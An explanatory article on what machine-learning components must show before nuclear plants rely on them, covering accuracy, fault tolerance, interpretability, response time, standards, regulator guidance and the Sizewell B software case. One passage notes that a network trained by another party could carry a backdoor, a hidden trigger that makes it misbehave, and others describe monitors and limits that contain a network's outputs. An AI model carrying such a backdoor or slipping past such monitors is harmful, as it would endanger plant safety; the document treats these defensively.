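# Safety requirements for machine learning in nuclear power plants: accuracy, fault tolerance, interpretability and real-time performance

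## What a nuclear plant's safety systems do, and the four requirements

Safety requirements for machine learning in nuclear power plants are the conditions a machine-learning component must meet before a plant may rely on it. The behaviour of such a component comes from data rather than from rules that someone wrote. Nuclear engineers have used computers in safety systems for decades, but the standards for those computers are based on the assumption that someone can specify in advance what the machine should do and then check that it does so. That assumption fails for a component trained on data. Four requirements matter most in deciding whether to trust one: accuracy, fault tolerance, interpretability and real-time performance. What a component must do to meet each requirement depends on what the plant's safety systems are for.

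A nuclear power plant uses heat from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, to make steam that drives a turbine. The plant has three safety functions, which are tasks it must perform to prevent or limit a release of radiation. It must control the chain reaction, cool the fuel and keep radioactive material inside the plant. Stopping the chain reaction takes seconds, but the fuel needs cooling for far longer because the products of fission keep decaying and giving off heat. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts still produces around 200 megawatts of heat just after shutdown, and about 15 megawatts a day later. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel melted because the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling.

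Designers never rely on a single device for a safety function. They use defence in depth, which puts several layers between a fault and the public: sound construction to prevent faults, control systems to correct small deviations, safety systems to stop an accident, further measures to contain an accident that has damaged the fuel, and emergency plans for the area around the plant. A layer adds protection only if it still works after whatever defeated the previous layer, so the layers' independence matters as much as their number.

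Equipment also has a safety class, which reflects how much safety depends on it. A higher class brings stricter requirements for design, testing and evidence. The system that shuts the reactor down is in the highest class, while an office computer has no class. The same term can refer to different classes in different countries. In the United States, "safety-related" equipment is the top class, but British writers often use the term for a middle class, below "safety-critical".

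### From sensor to trip

The reactor protection system automatically shuts the reactor down when measurements cross set limits. One such measurement is coolant pressure, which is normally about 15.5 megapascals (about 150 times atmospheric pressure) in a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type. A typical plant measures it with four parallel channels, each a complete set of sensors and logic with separate cables and power supplies. In each channel, a sensor turns the pressure into an electrical signal, and electronics convert the signal into a number and compare it with a fixed limit, the set point. If the number is too high, the channel sends a shutdown signal. When any two of the four channels do this, circuit breakers open and cut the current that holds the control rods above the core. The rods, which absorb neutrons, fall into the core under their own weight within two or three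 seconds, and the chain reaction dies away. Engineers call this rapid automatic shutdown a trip.

Voting prevents a single failed channel from blocking a trip that the plant needs or causing a spurious trip, which is one without a real reason. The wiring is also fail-safe, since a loss of power drops the rods. The plant can take a channel out of service for testing while the others keep working, though with less redundancy. *Trends in Nuclear Instrumentation and Control Systems 2025* (Ohlson and Olandersson, 2025) reports on a large American conference from the standpoint of engineers at two Swedish plants. It describes how Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia saved thousands of hours of work a year by dropping about 100 periodic tests and relying on the self-diagnosis built into the digital equipment.

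The set point has to lie below the pressure that the plant must never exceed. How far below depends on the equipment. In simplified form:

set point ≤ limit − measurement error − (rate of rise × response time)

Suppose the limit is 17.2 megapascals, the measurement can be wrong by 0.2, the pressure in the worst accident rises by 0.25 each second, and the rods take two seconds to take effect. The set point can then be no higher than 17.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 16.5 megapascals. The error, rate and delay must all be worst-case values. If the measurement error is usually 0.05 but occasionally 0.6, a set point that allows for only 0.05 could let the pressure exceed the limit when the larger error occurs.

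A reviewer can check this trip almost completely, because the rule is a single comparison. Checking is harder for quantities that no sensor reads directly, such as how close the hottest fuel rod is to overheating, because the plant has to calculate them from several readings at once. A trained network might do this more accurately than a conventional formula, or faster than a full physics calculation, and this is one way machine learning could enter a protection system.

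### How a network comes to behave as it does

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds the results and one more learned number, and applies a simple rule to the sum, often "keep it if positive, otherwise output zero". The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next, and a deep network has many layers. Even a small network that uses two layers of 50 neurons to estimate one temperature from 20 plant readings contains 3,651 learned numbers, and the largest networks contain billions.

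To train such a network, engineers collect examples: sets of readings x, each with the right answer y. They start from random weights w and compute the average error L(w) over all the examples, for instance the mean of (f(x; w) − y)², where f(x; w) is the network's output. Calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to make L smaller. The training program moves every weight a small step that way,

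w ← w − η∇L(w),

where ∇L is the list of slopes and η the size of the step, and then repeats the process thousands or millions of times. This is supervised learning, in which every example carries its expected output. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British consultancy wrote for the country's nuclear regulator, distinguishes it from unsupervised learning, where the data have no such labels, and from reinforcement learning, where the program searches for behaviour that earns the highest numerical reward.

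Developers use some of the data, the validation set, to follow progress during training, and keep a separate test set out of training entirely. Only the test set gives a fair estimate of the error, and only for conditions like those it contains. A network's tested range is the set of conditions for which developers trained and tested it, and nobody knows its accuracy outside that range. This is a problem for nuclear plants because, although decades of records cover normal operation, real accidents are so rare that examples of them come almost entirely from simulations.

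A network's weights can stay fixed after training or keep changing as new data arrive. Adelard considers changing weights infeasible to justify in most cases, because someone would have to show that every possible future change is safe. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes mock assurance cases that regulators and plant operators drew up together, and it too covers only networks that stop learning before use.

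No one in this process writes down the right output for every input. If engineers could do that, they could probably program the task without AI. Conventional software does have such a specification, at least in principle, so a reviewer of the pressure trip can compare the code with the sentence "trip above 16.5 megapascals". A network usually has a broad aim, such as recognising people in an image, and a body of training data. Adelard argues that the data are then the real specification, and that they will probably differ in places from what the designer intended.

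That argument is weaker for surrogate models, which are fast learned approximations of slow physics simulations. A reviewer can check the network's output for any input against the simulation, but each check requires a slow run, and the simulation is itself an approximation of the plant.

Reading the network does not show whether it meets the requirements, because nobody can match particular weights to particular requirements. This also makes errors hard to correct. To fix one, developers change the data or the model and usually retrain, which alters the output for all inputs, not just the faulty ones, so they must repeat every test.

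Testing every possible input is impractical. If each of the 20 readings takes only ten values, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Conventional software can have just as many inputs, but an engineer can read its branches and test each one. A network's output may jump between neighbouring inputs, so correct results for two inputs are weak evidence about the inputs between them. Adelard therefore thinks it very unlikely that testing alone can give the confidence that a nuclear plant needs. A fixed network is deterministic and fails on the same inputs every time, but since no one can list those inputs, Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures as random, much as engineers treat the failures of a worn valve. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated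 set, avoids the sampling problem where it is feasible, though someone must still state the property.

### Four requirements that a component could fail

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Words such as "accurate" and "explainable" add little to a safety case unless they are defined precisely enough that a component could fail to meet them.

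Accuracy means a bounded error over stated conditions, including rare ones. That is, |f(x) − y(x)| ≤ ε for every x in a stated set, where y(x) is the true value and ε is the error that the plant can tolerate. If nobody can show this for every x, a weaker, probabilistic version requires that the error exceed ε no more than a stated fraction of the time in each listed class of conditions. The limit has to hold in each class because a program can be accurate overall and still fail in rare conditions. If one reading in 10,000 comes from an accident, a program that always outputs "normal" is right 99.99% of the time but misses every accident. Adelard expects surprises on such rare inputs, which the training data represent poorly, for example when other equipment has failed.

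For yes-or-no outputs, missed trips and spurious trips need separate bounds because they do different kinds of harm. Developers can tune a network towards the safer mistake, but Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) warns that a component with a high false-positive rate can increase risk by putting stress on operators and other plant systems, even if the component itself has no safety role.

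Fault tolerance means acceptable behaviour when sensors, hardware or the network itself fail. A checkable requirement lists the faults and the permitted response to each. For example, if any one of 20 sensors is dead, frozen or drifting by up to 2%, the output stays within ε, or the component marks it as invalid and the channel votes to trip. The list would also include hardware faults, such as a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1 and changes a weight. Ohlson and Olandersson observe that a failed digital instrument affects the plant in the same ways as a failed analogue one. It gives a wrong value, no value or a fault signal, but the causes are harder to find beforehand.

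Of these, the wrong value is the most troublesome for a network, which can produce a plausible but false number even when every sensor and chip is working properly, so detection matters a great deal. Adelard's route map grades a component's risk by its effect on safety functions and by whether conventional monitors or a human supervisor would notice a failure. A component with a significant effect is medium risk if its failures are easy to detect and high risk if they are not. For a minor effect, the corresponding grades are low and medium. Adelard left out the frequency of failures because it may be very hard to estimate how likely a network is to go wrong on inputs unlike its training data.

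Interpretability means that a specified person can check why an output arose, for a stated purpose. An operator with ten minutes to act on a diagnosis needs to see which readings support it. An engineer investigating a spurious trip has weeks, and needs to reproduce the output and trace it back. An assessor deciding on a licence wants reasons to expect the system to behave well on untested inputs. A method that serves the engineer may be useless to the operator, so calling a network "explainable" means little without specifying for whom and for what purpose. A plant could test the claim by giving the intended person a mixture of sound and faulty outputs, with their explanations, and counting how many of the faulty ones that person catches in the time available. The explanation also has to reflect the computation that produced the output. Adelard questions whether chain-of-thought, the reasoning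 that some language models write out before answering, meets this requirement, since it may give traceability without being a real explanation.

How much interpretability a component needs depends on its job. In its policy paper on a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation, ONR (2024) ties the level to the safety claim. Where conventional measures run in parallel and control the risk, the plant's operator only has to show that an AI failure could do no harm. A safety-critical function requires correspondingly more interpretability, which may reduce performance. Ohlson and Olandersson left their conference with the impression of a clear trade-off between performance and explainability, and with the suggestion that developers start with interpretable models and use opaque ones only when they can justify it.

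Putting a person in charge of an opaque component is not a sufficient safeguard. Adelard compares that person to a safety driver in an autonomous car, who is useful only if they can recognise that the car is driving dangerously and stop it in time.

Real-time performance means a guaranteed worst-case response time, not a fast average. The total delay from sensing, transmission, computation, voting and rod movement must not exceed the time set by accident analysis. The network contributes its worst-case execution time, which is the longest its computation can take on given hardware. Suppose a component has a deadline of 100 milliseconds and takes five on average, but two seconds once in a million runs. It fails the requirement, and if it runs ten times a second, it will miss the deadline about once a day.

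Simple networks have an advantage here because they do the same number of multiplications for every input. Most of the variation in their computing time comes from the hardware, where processors share memory and switch between jobs. Language models are at a disadvantage because their computing time depends on the length of the answer, which varies from one question to the next. Speed also conflicts with the other requirements. Extra layers may reduce the error and extra checks may catch a failed sensor, but both use some of the limited time available.

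### Where plants use machine learning today

The most widespread machine learning in nuclear plants deals with documents. In August 2026 the Californian start-up Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available across the US fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that three industry bodies had chosen the company through a competition and worked with it on the product. They were the Nuclear Energy Institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

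NIVA began with two assistants. One uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and the other searches records of past plant events by meaning as well as by keyword. NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search model fetches relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), Atomic Canyon trained its search models on more than 53 million pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NIVA launched after a six-month pilot, and its early users included Constellation, which operates 21 reactors.

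In March 2026, Austin (2026) presented *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* to the Commission's AI symposium on behalf of EPRI, with a note that all the screenshots showed unverified output. The timetable at that point put a third assistant, for troubleshooting, in the second quarter of 2026. In August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year.

*IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported in October that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. Another supplier, Nuclearn, counted more than 65 US partners. Both companies' language models give their output to people and are kept well away from plant operations. This reduces the risk, but Adelard points out that even an advisory system can pose a high risk if it could mislead operators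 about critical decisions. An assistant that drafts plans for degraded components will come closer to such decisions than a search tool does.

Individual plants had started earlier. Atomic Canyon announced an installation at Diablo Canyon in California in November 2024, and the plant's owner hoped to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*. Other tools deal with the reactor itself. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* mentions ThermalLimits.ai, which Blue Wave AI Labs developed with two plant operators to forecast thermal limits in boiling-water reactors. Those limits protect the fuel from overheating, so the forecasts matter for safety, but forecasting is a different task from tripping the reactor. Ohlson and Olandersson also heard several accounts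 of AI that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. Most of these tools covered a single system in a plant, and each had taken a lot of work to build. Many of those present thought that only designs with a human in the loop would be acceptable for controlling today's plants in the near future.

In Britain, ONR wrote in April 2024 that nobody in the civil nuclear sector had yet used AI to deliver critical safety or security functions. In March 2026 Adelard judged the industry to be at an early stage of the first phase of regulating and deploying such systems. A month later ONR found "only limited examples of deployment in operational applications", particularly in support of safety-related functions. The 2024 claim very probably still holds, since neither later statement identifies a critical function that AI has since taken over, though neither repeats the claim. The stated aim of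 ONR's 2026 project was a gradual shift from uses with little autonomy and little safety significance towards uses with more of both. Its two test cases were reading weld radiographs and sorting radioactive waste.

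## What nuclear regulators and standards ask of machine learning

No international nuclear standard yet sets requirements for machine learning in a safety system. Anyone who wants to use machine learning this way has to start from the standards for conventional computers and work out with a regulator how to handle the requirements that do not fit it.

IEC 61513, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the top-level standard for instrumentation and control equipment important to a plant's safety. Its third edition, IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2026), replaced the 2011 edition in June 2026. IEC sorts the functions of this equipment into categories A, B and C, and the systems that perform them into classes 1, 2 and 3. Tripping the reactor belongs in category A, the most important. IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions, and the American standard IEEE 7-4.3.2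 sets criteria for digital devices in safety systems. IEC and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) are preparing a joint edition of IEC 60880, which was still a draft when the new IEC 61513 appeared.

IEC based the 2026 edition on principles rather than technologies so that it would stay relevant. It applies to hardwired circuits, programs that run on processors, and programmed chips. A neural network on a processor therefore falls within its scope, although the list of main changes since 2011 includes nothing about AI. The edition has no exemption or special route for such a network, which has to meet the same requirements as any other program.

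### Five demands and how far a deep network can meet them

IEC describes a safety lifecycle that starts from the plant's safety goals. Engineers turn these goals into requirements for the control equipment as a whole, and then into requirements for each system. They then specify, design, build, test and install each system. At each stage they check the result against the stage before. Developers may follow a different lifecycle if they still satisfy the requirements, so the trial and error of training a network is not an obstacle in itself. The difficulties with machine learning concern five things the lifecycle depends on.

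**Complete requirements.** IEC treats "complete and precise requirements" as a precondition for everything that follows. Engineers can write some of a network's requirements in the usual way, such as the readings it will receive, its deadline and its response to a dead sensor. They usually cannot state the right output for every input. They also cannot require zero errors, because the network will get some inputs wrong. Adelard therefore recommends stating a range of inputs and an acceptable level of performance, which can vary with the type of error. For instance, a component that detects structural defects might have to find a higher share of large defects than small ones, and might be allowed more false alarms than misses. An assessor can test such a requirement, but it is weaker than the rule "trip above 16.5 megapascals", which allows no errors.

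**Traceability.** An assessor should be able to trace each requirement through the design and code to a test. In the pressure trip, the requirement leads to a single comparison and a handful of tests. This tracing fails for a deep network because no particular weights correspond to a requirement. Developers can trace only the network's history: the data and their origin, the version of the training program, and its settings. They need to record all of these because even changing the order of the training examples can significantly alter the result. An investigator can use the record to rebuild a network that failed, but it does not show that the network meets its requirements. If engineers later replace a sensor with a different type, the old training and test data may no longer represent the network's inputs, and the operator may have to reopen the safety case.

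**Predictable behaviour.** A fixed network is predictable only for inputs that someone has tried. Engineers test conventional software mainly at its boundaries, assuming that they know where those are and that the program behaves uniformly between them. They can learn most of what they need to know about the pressure trip from tests at 16.4 and 16.6 megapascals. A network's boundaries may be too convoluted to find, and networks have failed far from any boundary that engineers expected. A network may also be so sensitive to small changes that ordinary sensor noise makes its output swing while the plant is steady. Some networks attach a confidence score to each output, but Adelard advises against relying on these scores in operation because there is little evidence that they match the probability that the output is correct. Where feasible, formal verification could establish how a network behaves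 on untested inputs.

**Qualified tools.** IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2 set requirements for software tools such as compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, because a faulty tool can put a fault into sound code. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) discuss how to classify AI tools. They ask whether the tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether someone can verify its output by other means.

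The same questions apply to the program that trains a network. An engineer can check for faults introduced by a compiler by comparing its output with the source code, but there is no source code to compare with the weights that a training program produces. Qualification can show that the training program calculates correctly, but a correct program still produces a poor network if the data are poor. Many developers also start from a network that another company trained, and may know little about the data used to train it. Adelard warns that such a network could contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave.

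In Britain, the case for a computer-based safety system rests on two legs. "Production excellence" shows that the developers followed good practice from specification to commissioning. "Independent confidence-building measures" are a separate, thorough assessment of whether the system is fit for its purpose. Adelard expects both legs to be weak for a neural network. Good practice in training varies with the algorithm and the data, and it quickly goes out of date. Even settled practice would help less than it does in conventional software, where each stage of development catches faults from earlier stages.

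An independent team can use static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to prove that the code that runs the network contains no run-time errors such as division by zero. The team can do little with the weights except test them. Developers tend to split one collection of data into a training set and a test set, so if the collection is missing a class of accidents, the test will not reveal the gap. Independent assessors would therefore need their own data. Adelard's route map suggests that ONR consider replacing the two legs with a finer structure of claims, arguments and evidence.

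A network could be more accurate than the formula it replaces and still meet none of the five requirements, because they concern what an assessor can establish before the network goes into service.

### Standards written for AI

IEC started preparing for AI before it revised its main standard. *Nuclear facilities* (IEC TR 63468, 2023) is an IEC technical report, so it sets no requirements. It surveys possible uses of AI, including virtual sensors, which estimate a quantity from other measurements, and proposes a three-tier structure for future nuclear AI standards. Because AI affects almost every working group in the IEC subcommittee for nuclear instrumentation, the report also recommends a new group to coordinate the work. IEC concentrated on uses unrelated to safety because the technology was still changing and nuclear regulators had not yet established a framework for it, but it did not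 rule out safety uses later.

Three years later, the new IEC 61513 shows little sign of that plan, and its bibliography contains no AI standard. In 2024, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC predicted that AI standards specific to the nuclear industry were unlikely in the near future. In March 2026, Adelard still considered AI standards in general too immature to be a solid basis for assessment.

More has happened in functional safety, the wider field that deals with equipment whose correct operation protects people. IEC 61513 is part of it, as the nuclear version of a general standard called IEC 61508. In January 2024 a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, distinguished three ways to combine AI with safety functions:

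- AI can be part of the safety function, as in a network that decides when to trip the reactor.
- A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls.
- Engineers can use AI to design or develop a safety function.

These arrangements need different evidence. An assessor can apply the existing standards to a conventional guard, and engineers have time to check a design that AI helped to produce. If a network trips the reactor directly, there is no conventional guard to assess and no time for engineers to check the network's output before it takes effect.

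ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 now in preparation, covers the same three arrangements but includes requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies to all types of AI and gives details specific to machine learning. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the part with the requirements as a companion to existing functional safety standards. Another part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The specification could give nuclear developers a common vocabulary and a set of methods, but they would still have to satisfy IEC 61513.

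### What three regulators advise

There is no standard, so the joint paper from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC in September 2024 is the closest thing nuclear regulators have to a shared position. It has no legal force. The three regulators describe its contents as principles rather than requirements or guidance, and say that one regulator's acceptance of a system does not commit the others. They sort AI systems into four regions by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts.

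| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: tools that help to design or maintain safety systems | Region four: AI-optimised control and protection |
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one: the most freedom in deployment | Region two: less time for people to step in |

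Regions three and four differ mainly in whether people have time to check the AI's output before it is used. They can check a proposed design before anyone builds it, but they may be unable to check a control action before the plant carries it out. For design and maintenance tools, the regulators therefore want a robust check of every output, because an unnoticed error could do serious harm and could affect several reactors at once if they use the same tool. In region four, either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to make up for its failure.

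The regions don't provide a way to quantify the risk, and placing a system in the right one requires someone to foresee its effects. In the regulators' example of how this can go wrong, an operator uses AI to analyse maintenance data from the turbine, which is not a safety system, and to decide which maintenance tasks to drop. With less maintenance, the turbine is more likely to trip unnecessarily. Those turbine trips lead to reactor trips, and the reactor protection system has to act more often than it should.

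The extra trips matter because each one is another chance for the protection system to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the system has to act once a year and has a one in 10,000 chance of failing to act when called on (its probability of failure on demand). A failure to trip would then occur once in 10,000 years on average. If dropping maintenance raises the number of demands to three a year, the average becomes about once every 3,300 years, even though the protection system is unchanged and the AI has no connection to it.

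A component can also move between regions when someone finds a new use for it. The regulators give the hypothetical example of an image-recognition program that watches for fire in an auxiliary building with no safety role. Someone might be tempted to use it in a room full of safety equipment, where a missed fire would matter much more. The developers may never have trained the program for the conditions in that room.

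Much of the paper's advice follows from a preference for simple technology. The simpler a system is, the more completely engineers can list the ways it might fail. Reactor operators can memorise a conventional logic circuit and notice when it malfunctions, but they cannot do this with a deep neural network. AI may therefore be the wrong choice where it complicates a straightforward system. Where it is worth using, the regulators suggest pairing it with the simplest possible technology to stop unknown failures from causing harm.

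They also describe how an operator might proceed without an AI standard, using the example of an AI system that helps control-room staff make decisions. The operator would collect the standards for control rooms, software safety and safety classes, and identify where they cannot apply to AI. It would then address the risk in each gap, for example by adding a conventional system to which the standards apply in full. This gives a developer a starting point, but it works only if conventional equipment can cover the gaps.

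No method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. In the paper's central advice, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC therefore suggest that a system's integrity, meaning how far a plant can count on it to perform its function, may have to come from the architecture around the AI. Conventional equipment can limit the AI's inputs and outputs. If every output within those limits is safe, an assessor can trust the limits instead of the network. Engineers can also isolate the AI from other systems, monitor it, and divide it into small modules so that they can trace a fault to one module.

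The regulators do not present this as a complete solution. They write that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify, and that in others no conventional system could step in effectively. Some failures, however, may be tolerable. For example, AI that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material, might occasionally damage the enclosure, but that risk may be negligible compared with the reduction in workers' radiation dose.

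### The American search for gaps

In June 2023, the NRC also began an assessment of its own regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with the regulations. The Southwest Research Institute carried out the assessment and found potential gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven. The results came out in October 2024. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, summarised them at a public workshop and reported an NRC working group's evaluation of them.

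The gaps fall into eight categories. One is guides that imply a person will perform some action manually. Another is habitability, or whether people can live and work in places such as the control room, which raises new questions if a plant runs autonomously. The others are special computations, software for critical applications, support for radiation safety, test programmes before and during start-up that may leave AI out, periodic testing and monitoring, and a miscellaneous group that includes training and human factors. Existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily address these gaps.

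The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, systematic testing for rare events, fail-safe design and detection in safety systems, and the testing of computations and predictions. These subjects mostly concern accuracy and fault tolerance, and none refers to interpretability or response time. The institute also advised the NRC to look at the work of other federal agencies and run a pilot programme with technology the industry is likely to use.

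Dennis reported that the working group had discussed nine ways to respond. The five it preferred were all forms of guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI. It was less keen on revising the existing guides one by one, relying on consensus AI standards or making no changes, and it ranked new rulemaking last. It recommended starting with specific topics, such as online monitoring, and choosing the most suitable type of document for each.

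This approach fits a technology that changes faster than regulations do, but Dennis acknowledged that until the guidance exists, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. In the meantime, the working group proposed that applicants meet the NRC early and share drafts.

Since then, the NRC's published work on AI has mostly concerned its own use of the technology. Its *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* describes tools that would help staff review documents, analyse data and spot safety trends. The NRC says a public workshop on 15 September 2026 covered the agency's internal uses and progress on regulatory and technical questions for the industry. The agency and its French and German partners are developing a framework for regulators who want to use language-processing software. The American part of the project deals with classifying and analysing reports of plant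 events, and leaves the judgement to experts.

The NRC last reviewed its web page on this work on 5 November 2026. Most of the page now uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) where an earlier NRC page used "AI". The term usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, but the NRC also applies it to simple tools, such as software that sorts event reports. The page gives no new definition and announces no new requirements under that name. Guidance for particular applications is still to come.

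The same page describes the current framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas where clarification might help. The NRC assessed whether its rules can accommodate an application that involves AI, and they mostly can. The rules do not settle what evidence would justify putting a deep network in a protection system. The assessment is therefore consistent with the joint paper, in which CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that standards for nuclear AI do not yet provide sufficient assurance in high-consequence applications.

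### How Adelard grades the risk

ONR commissioned Adelard's two reports of March 2026 to prepare for such applications in Britain. One report examines why AI is hard to assure, and the other, a route map, sets out a programme of research and regulation. The route map builds on the regulators' four regions but grades autonomy, on four levels, separately from the consequences of failure.

| Level of autonomy | What the system does | Risk grade |
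|---|---|---|
| Informative | Provides information without suggesting an action | Low |
| Advisory | Suggests an action, which an operator must accept | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions of limited scope, such as moving one actuator, while an operator can intervene | Medium |
| Fully autonomous | Plans and carries out complex actions across several systems | High |

The grades are relative, since the risk depends on what the system does in the plant. They use the consequence scale described earlier, which is based on a failure's effect on safety functions and how easy the failure is to detect. A component with no effect on safety functions is low risk even if its failures are hard to detect, but the operator has to show that it has no effect.

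The autonomy and consequence scales can give the same system different grades. An advisory system that occasionally gives plausible but wrong advice about a critical operation is low risk by autonomy but high risk by consequence. Adelard recognises that advice can be dangerous but gives no rule for combining the grades. A cautious assessor would use the higher grade, because the autonomy scale relies on a person to filter the output, and that person may miss a plausible error.

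Adelard proposes introducing AI in order of difficulty. Systems with minimal safety risk come first, such as those that predict when equipment will need maintenance or draw an operator's attention to particular alarms. The second group is safety-related systems that the rest of the plant can keep within bounds, including an AI trip system backed up by a conventional system or an operator. The third group is systems that are hard to monitor but have a safe state to fall back on. For example, a simpler program, such as a decision tree, could cross-check a deep network's decisions. Safety-critical components come last, and Adelard expects restrictions on their design, perhaps including a ban on full autonomy without effective human supervision. These could become so strict that AI offers no advantage over conventional equipment.

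Maintenance prediction is among the minimal-risk examples. Adelard has in mind a tool that prompts the plant to service or replace parts before they fail, whereas the tool in the regulators' turbine example recommends removing maintenance. Servicing a pump unnecessarily usually wastes money, but skipping service that it needs can reduce a safety margin without anyone noticing. The same software could make both kinds of recommendation, so an assessor would have to look at how the plant uses it.

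The route map allows one to five years for the first acceptance of AI in applications with low integrity requirements, and three to ten years for critical systems such as those in control rooms. Adelard says the pace will depend on the industry's appetite for AI and the speed of research. It lists eleven research topics, including how to define explainability for nuclear operations and what testing can and cannot show. ONR would need both answers before it could apply firm requirements for interpretability or accuracy.

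### How much the architecture can do

Adelard concludes that, with current technology, an AI component cannot be as reliable as conventional software, because the problems of specification and testing are effectively insurmountable for all but the simplest applications. Some uses may still be justifiable, because British operators have to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and a component of uncertain reliability can reduce the total risk. The safety case would then mostly concern the system around the component. An operator might argue that the plant can tolerate any failure of the component, that other equipment or people will prevent harm, or that the component removes more risk than it adds.

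A design that tolerates any failure of the network is easiest to defend when the network's range of outputs is small. For example, a network might adjust a control setting within fixed limits after engineers have shown that every setting within those limits is safe. This safety argument does not depend on the network's accuracy, but it is also no reason to use the network. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would not cause an immediate hazard either. The operator still needs evidence that the network works better than a conventional controller.

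Fixed limits are not enough when the safe output depends on the state of the plant. Opening a valve may be right in one situation and dangerous in another. Monitors can help by checking whether the inputs lie in the tested range, looking for signs of trouble inside the network, or comparing its outputs with known safe bounds. Each of these methods has weaknesses. Checking that a temperature lies between two values is easy, but checking that a camera image has the right lighting may be impossible with current technology. Even with simple readings, every value can be normal while the combination is absent from the training data.

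A conventional monitor usually cannot compute the correct output, because if it could, the plant would use it instead of the network. It can reject plainly unsafe outputs but will miss plausible errors. It also needs a safe response when it detects a problem. Often no conventional system can take over the network's task, so control passes to a person, who may have little time to understand what has happened.

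Adelard's example of an AI trip with a conventional backup shows the benefits and limits of architecture. If the conventional trip keeps its set point, and the network can order a trip but never block one, the plant keeps its existing protection even when the network misses an accident. If the network detects some accidents earlier, the plant gains time. The main drawback is spurious trips, but engineers can measure their frequency by connecting the network to a running plant without giving it any control. An assessor could accept this arrangement without knowing how often the network misses an accident.

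That would change if the operator used the network's earlier warnings to justify raising the conventional set point and running the reactor closer to its limits. The plant would then depend on the network in every accident where the raised set point made the conventional trip act too late, and the safety case would have to quantify the network's reliability.

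## The Sizewell B protection system: how much testing proves a failure rate

Britain had to quantify the reliability of protection software in the early 1990s, when state-owned Nuclear Electric was building Sizewell B in Suffolk, the first British reactor to use computers in its primary protection system. This was hard to do even though the software was conventional and had a written specification. According to a ministerial answer in Parliament (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), a predecessor of ONR, would not consent to the software's operation until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case.

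### A target of one in a thousand

The reactor has two protection systems. The primary system runs identical software in four channels with two-out-of-four voting. The secondary system is hardwired and contains no computers. According to an earlier answer in Hansard (1989), the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against the "less unlikely" ones.

The safety case needed a probability of failure on demand of one in 1,000 (10⁻³) from the primary system and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) from the hardwired system. These figures come from *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group that later reviewed the case. They cover only failures to trip the reactor and keep it safely shut down. Spurious trips had a separate limit.

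The computers therefore had the easier target, although they covered more faults. That can be acceptable if the faults that only they cover are rare. For example, if a fault occurs once a year and the two systems fail independently, both miss it once in ten million years. A fault that only the computers cover is missed just as rarely if it occurs once in 10,000 years. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and Littlewood and colleagues preferred to base the case for a hardwired backup on its extreme simplicity, which can rule out some kinds of design fault altogether.

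The target was also less strict than the lowest failure rate NII thought anyone could demonstrate. In 1991 it had judged that software could support a claim of about 10⁻⁴ if the software fully met a demanding set of conditions, and that a claim of 10⁻⁵ was impracticable with the techniques of the time.

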